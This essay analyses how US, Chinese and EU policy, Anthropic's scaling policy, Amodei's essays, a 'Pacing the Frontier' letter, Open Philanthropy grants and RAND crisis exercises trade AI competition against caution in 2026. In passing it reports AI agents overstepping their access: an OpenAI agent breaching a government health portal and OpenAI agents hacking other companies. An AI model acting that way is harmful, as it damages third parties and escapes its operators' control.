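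| Trade | Each side gets something on a different question | The EU's changes to its AI Act |
| Condition | A fact about rivals decides which frame applies | Anthropic's rule for pausing |
| Means and end | Success in one frame buys time for the other | Amodei's case for an American lead |
| Option | People prepare a policy without adopting it yet | The "Pacing the Frontier" letter |
| Split | Each frame gets part of a budget | Open Philanthropy's grants |

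What governments, companies and funders announce often differs from what they do. A useful check is whether their caution has ever stopped them from doing something that would have helped them compete.

### American policy: a goal with a weak limit

In July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. The plan's goal, global dominance in AI, comes from the competition frame. Most of its recommendations are to remove regulations, build data centres and sell American technology to allies. The plan also includes some limits from the caution frame. It calls for federal agencies to test the most advanced models for national security risks and pay for research on controlling AI, and for scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

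This resembles maximising one score while keeping another above a minimum. Suppose the government in the invented example wants the highest score if a rival's lead is dangerous, but insists on at least 25 if alignment is hard. It can't race, because Race scores 0 when alignment is hard, so it paces. If it insists on at least 40, it has to halt, and if it sets no minimum, it races. The policy depends on the minimum, and a government can sound careful while setting a minimum too low to rule out any option.

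In September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, whereas the permitting law Trump signed in December binds federal agencies.

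The accord will have worked if an auditor's objection delays a model that a company wanted to release. If companies override their auditors' objections, or show auditors only finished products, the accord limits very little. Trump doesn't seem to want a tight limit. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and he opposed any global regulation that might stifle it.

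### The US–China dialogue

In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead, according to Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Three months later, he was leading the American side in talks with China about the dangers of AI. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. The two teams met during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

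When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their published accounts are almost identical, but the White House's version, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also includes an agreement between the two leaders to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, doesn't include that agreement among its eight items and uses "AI" throughout. The difference in terms is small, but the two governments still have to define "incident", which will be harder.

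VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several experts on what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks each government first needs a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. This is realistic, since Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

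On 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership".

Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would address the danger of software deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major.

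The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and took effect on the day the two presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But Trump has resisted some tougher limits and suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

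The United States and China still take their goal from the competition frame, and their dialogue does little to limit how they pursue it. Neither government has agreed to build anything more slowly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

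An incident channel is still worth having because accidents can cause a crisis whether countries race to develop AI or pace themselves. The channel will have failed if one government learns of a serious accident in the other country from the news. The follow-up talks, which UDN reported were set for 27 November, were an early chance to agree on a reporting threshold.

### China: cooperation and its own chips

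Chinese leaders talk about caution more readily than Trump does. In Shenzhen, Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks from AI and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's same-day opposition to global rules.

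China's actions are also consistent with the competition frame. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls and thought this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. On the American side, Bessent similarly said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can get under American licences, while trying to build their own.

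For Chinese planners, making chips at home looks like a robust action. If the United States cuts off supplies, China will need the chips, and if relations improve, it will have a domestic industry and a stronger negotiating position. But Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, though he has an interest in saying that American controls work. If he is right, Chinese developers who rely on domestic chips will have less computing power for a long time.

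American officials can't easily infer China's intentions from its policy of making its own chips, because a government would need them whether it planned to race or simply didn't trust its supplier. Officials would learn more from evidence of how cautious China is, such as a Chinese rule requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents, followed by a report to Washington about an embarrassing one.

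### Europe: a law with later deadlines

The European Union started with a different kind of caution. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and most of those requirements were due to take effect in August 2026.

European officials began to worry that the rules would hold back European companies and that the technical standards would not be ready in time. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026.

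This looks more like the trades delegates make across several decisions than a compromise on a single decision. People who wanted relief for companies got more time, and people who wanted protection got new bans. But the bans address a different harm from the postponed duties, so they don't help a job applicant whom software rejects unfairly, who must wait another year or more for the duties to take effect.

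Few of these provisions have much to do with losing control of advanced AI. Since August 2025, the Act has imposed separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. An official using Karnofsky's caution frame would care far more about how strictly the EU enforces those duties.

A second postponement in 2027 would suggest that competitiveness was deciding the policy and that the new dates had never been a real commitment.

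### Anthropic: pausing only with a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, drops that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

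The new rule makes a company's caution depend on its competition. A reasonable argument for this is that only a company with a lead can slow frontier AI development as a whole by stopping alone.

The rule causes a problem when several companies use it, because at most one of them can have a significant lead over all the others. If three American companies are level, none of them has to pause, even if all three are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals. The country then has time to spare, but no company has to use it. A law that slowed all three at once would solve this, and Amodei proposed such a law in November.

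The condition is also hard to check, because Anthropic may not know how its rivals' unreleased models compare. It also has a financial reason to conclude that it has no lead. An outside evaluator could estimate the gap, but only with access to several companies' unreleased models. People should doubt the policy if Anthropic finds a serious danger while it is clearly ahead and carries on anyway, or if it defines "significant" only after seeing what a pause would involve.

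In practice, companies have slowed down for other reasons. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in late 2026 was short enough that a company with little or no lead could also have delayed that long, so it is a weak test of the rule. OpenAI paused some of its training because of an accident in July, when its agents hacked into other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the hack was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Whether OpenAI was ahead seems to have had little to do with the pause.

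### Amodei: a lead to spend on safety

Amodei published several long essays on AI policy in 2026, and his proposals became more cautious over the year. In the first, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he warned that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay's remedies were more worth reading than its warnings.

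One remedy combines the two frames. Amodei thought it unrealistic to slow AI down very much, but saw a way to slow it a little. Democracies would widen their lead by denying authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment. They could then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully and still come first.

By ChinaTalk's estimates, the American lead might grow to about 13 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow so closely. American developers could then work at 60% of full speed for about 32 months, instead of 15, before Chinese developers caught up.

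In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree that takes a full day to say hello. Then in July he called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", as Willison (2026) reports. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better model.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which appeared in September, set out three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. By November, Amodei wanted legal speed limits, well beyond the slight slowdown he had thought possible in January.

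Some critics find it inconsistent to ask China for cooperation while trying to cut off its chips. The Chinese commentators in Asia Times, who make a version of this complaint, think Washington asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they expect more controls anyway. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a slowdown was meant to preserve the American lead, since Amodei's plan depends on that lead.

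The two policies can coexist, though. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while Washington restricted technology exports to Moscow. How well the policies combine depends on whether the controls reduce a rival's willingness to agree by more than they increase the leader's ability to be careful. The Shenzhen summit provides a little evidence. Days after the new chip rule, both leaders promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But promising to talk is easy, so nobody yet knows whether China would accept a real limit on its AI development while under such controls.

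Other critics question Anthropic's motive. Quartz read the January essay partly as market positioning. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's products as well as America's lead, but it could still be good policy.

People who are more worried about alignment object that a year or two of careful work may not be enough. In a LessWrong discussion, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one commenter argued that Amodei had treated as a hidden assumption the carefully argued conclusion that advanced AI would ruthlessly pursue a narrow goal. If that conclusion is right, the work might need far more time.

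The plan's weakest point is the promise to use the lead for safety. A company or country that gains an extra six months can always find a reason to stay ahead instead, such as a new Chinese model. The six-week delay is a small sign that Anthropic will give up some time for safety. If export controls widen the gap and American companies don't test their models for longer than before, the lead will have advanced only the goals of the competition frame.

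### "Pacing the Frontier" and its critics

In a letter published on 28 July 2026, AI company employees ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They take no position on whether to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who leads the company Safe Superintelligence.

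Preparing for a slowdown without starting one keeps the option open. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that without this groundwork, governments and companies will be unable to coordinate later, or will have to do it in much worse ways. OpenAI also expressed support and said that the world might at some point need to pace AI.

Supporters want to pace AI for different reasons. The letter is about automated AI research, whereas Altman said pacing might give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". A slowdown to protect hospitals from cyberattacks could end once their defences improved. One meant to keep AI from building its successors might have to last until researchers could control those successors, which could take much longer.

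People have objected to the letter, and to pacing in general, for several reasons. Some think the letter's signatories ask for too little. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development urgently and ban superintelligence, and she said in November that this "can't wait until 2027". Because the letter specifies no trigger, readers can't tell from it when preparation has gone on for long enough, and companies can sign it and keep developing AI at full speed.

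The Trump administration objects to the international part, which the letter's signatories asked the American government to help lead. A tool for pacing AI development in rival countries needs rules that both countries accept, and Trump has said he opposes global regulation of AI. His administration's talks with China may be the closest substitute, but they cover accidents and testing methods, not the speed of development.

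Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. That is a good reason for employees to ask the government to act, but it doesn't justify companies doing nothing in the meantime. They could already share testing methods or let in outside evaluators without slowing down first.

Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. On 22 November, however, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans staying in control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He called for departing from the "default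 path", though that would not necessarily mean slowing down.

The effort to build verification tools will have failed if a government decides to slow AI down and cannot check whether anyone complies. A working test of verification methods at one or two data centres would be better evidence of progress than more signatures.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy's stated policy was to back several worldviews, but it is hard to tell from its AI grants what share each frame gets. In 2017, it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. In 2019, it gave $55 million to start CSET, the Georgetown think tank. In 2025, it invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical AI safety research.

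The last of these belongs in the caution frame, but the other two are harder to place. CSET studies chip exports and China's AI industry, so its work helps both officials who want to slow AI down and those who want to win the AI race. The funder made the OpenAI grant to gain some influence over how safely the company worked, but the grant also helped the company, which later set off much of the commercial race.

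Open Philanthropy's grants may have partly cancelled each other out. It funded OpenAI in 2017 and later supported people who work on AI regulation, while Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch a political fund for candidates friendly to the industry. Nobody could have known this in 2017, and OpenAI would probably have found other money. A funder can still learn from it by asking, before each grant, what the recipient would do if it became rich.

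These grants are also less diverse than they look, because they all rest on the assumption that AI will be extremely important. They would do less good if Narayanan and Kapoor were right that AI is a normal technology. Open Philanthropy guarded against that mostly by funding other causes, such as malaria prevention. This divides money between worldviews more than between caution and competition. A funder could check how its money was divided by asking people who hold each frame to classify the same grants and seeing where they disagreed.

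### RAND's crisis exercises

Officials keep their deliberations private, so it is hard to see which frame they used in real policy. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants discuss a simulated crisis, led by someone playing the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an urgent threat to American security or the economy and a signpost on the way to transformative AI.

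*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario about a robot insurgency that RAND ran four times. Players met as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior cabinet members, and had to recommend how the government should respond.

Another scenario began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that caused a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran it ten times with 119 participants in total, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. The scenario also involved states and other groups, so players had to deal with an accident and possible enemies at the same time.

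That mixture makes the exercises relevant to the choice between frames. In a pandemic, a government may need a rival's scientific data while also suspecting the rival of having made the virus. Officials who had thought only about misuse by enemies might withhold information that would help contain an accident, while those who had thought only about accidents might share too much.

The format still has limits as a test of strategy. Players come in after something has gone wrong, so they choose how to respond to a crisis but not the speed of AI development that led to it. They also know it's a game, and people who accept an invitation may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. Girven reports that RAND had collected more than 1,400 player hours by late 2025, but players in small groups influence each other's choices, so a session is closer to one observation than to a dozen.

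RAND could learn more about frames by changing one fact between sessions. It could tell half the groups that the United States is a year ahead of China and the other half that the two are level. The difference in their recommendations would show how much a lead affects officials' willingness to slow down. Amodei's plan and Anthropic's policy both assume that the effect is large.
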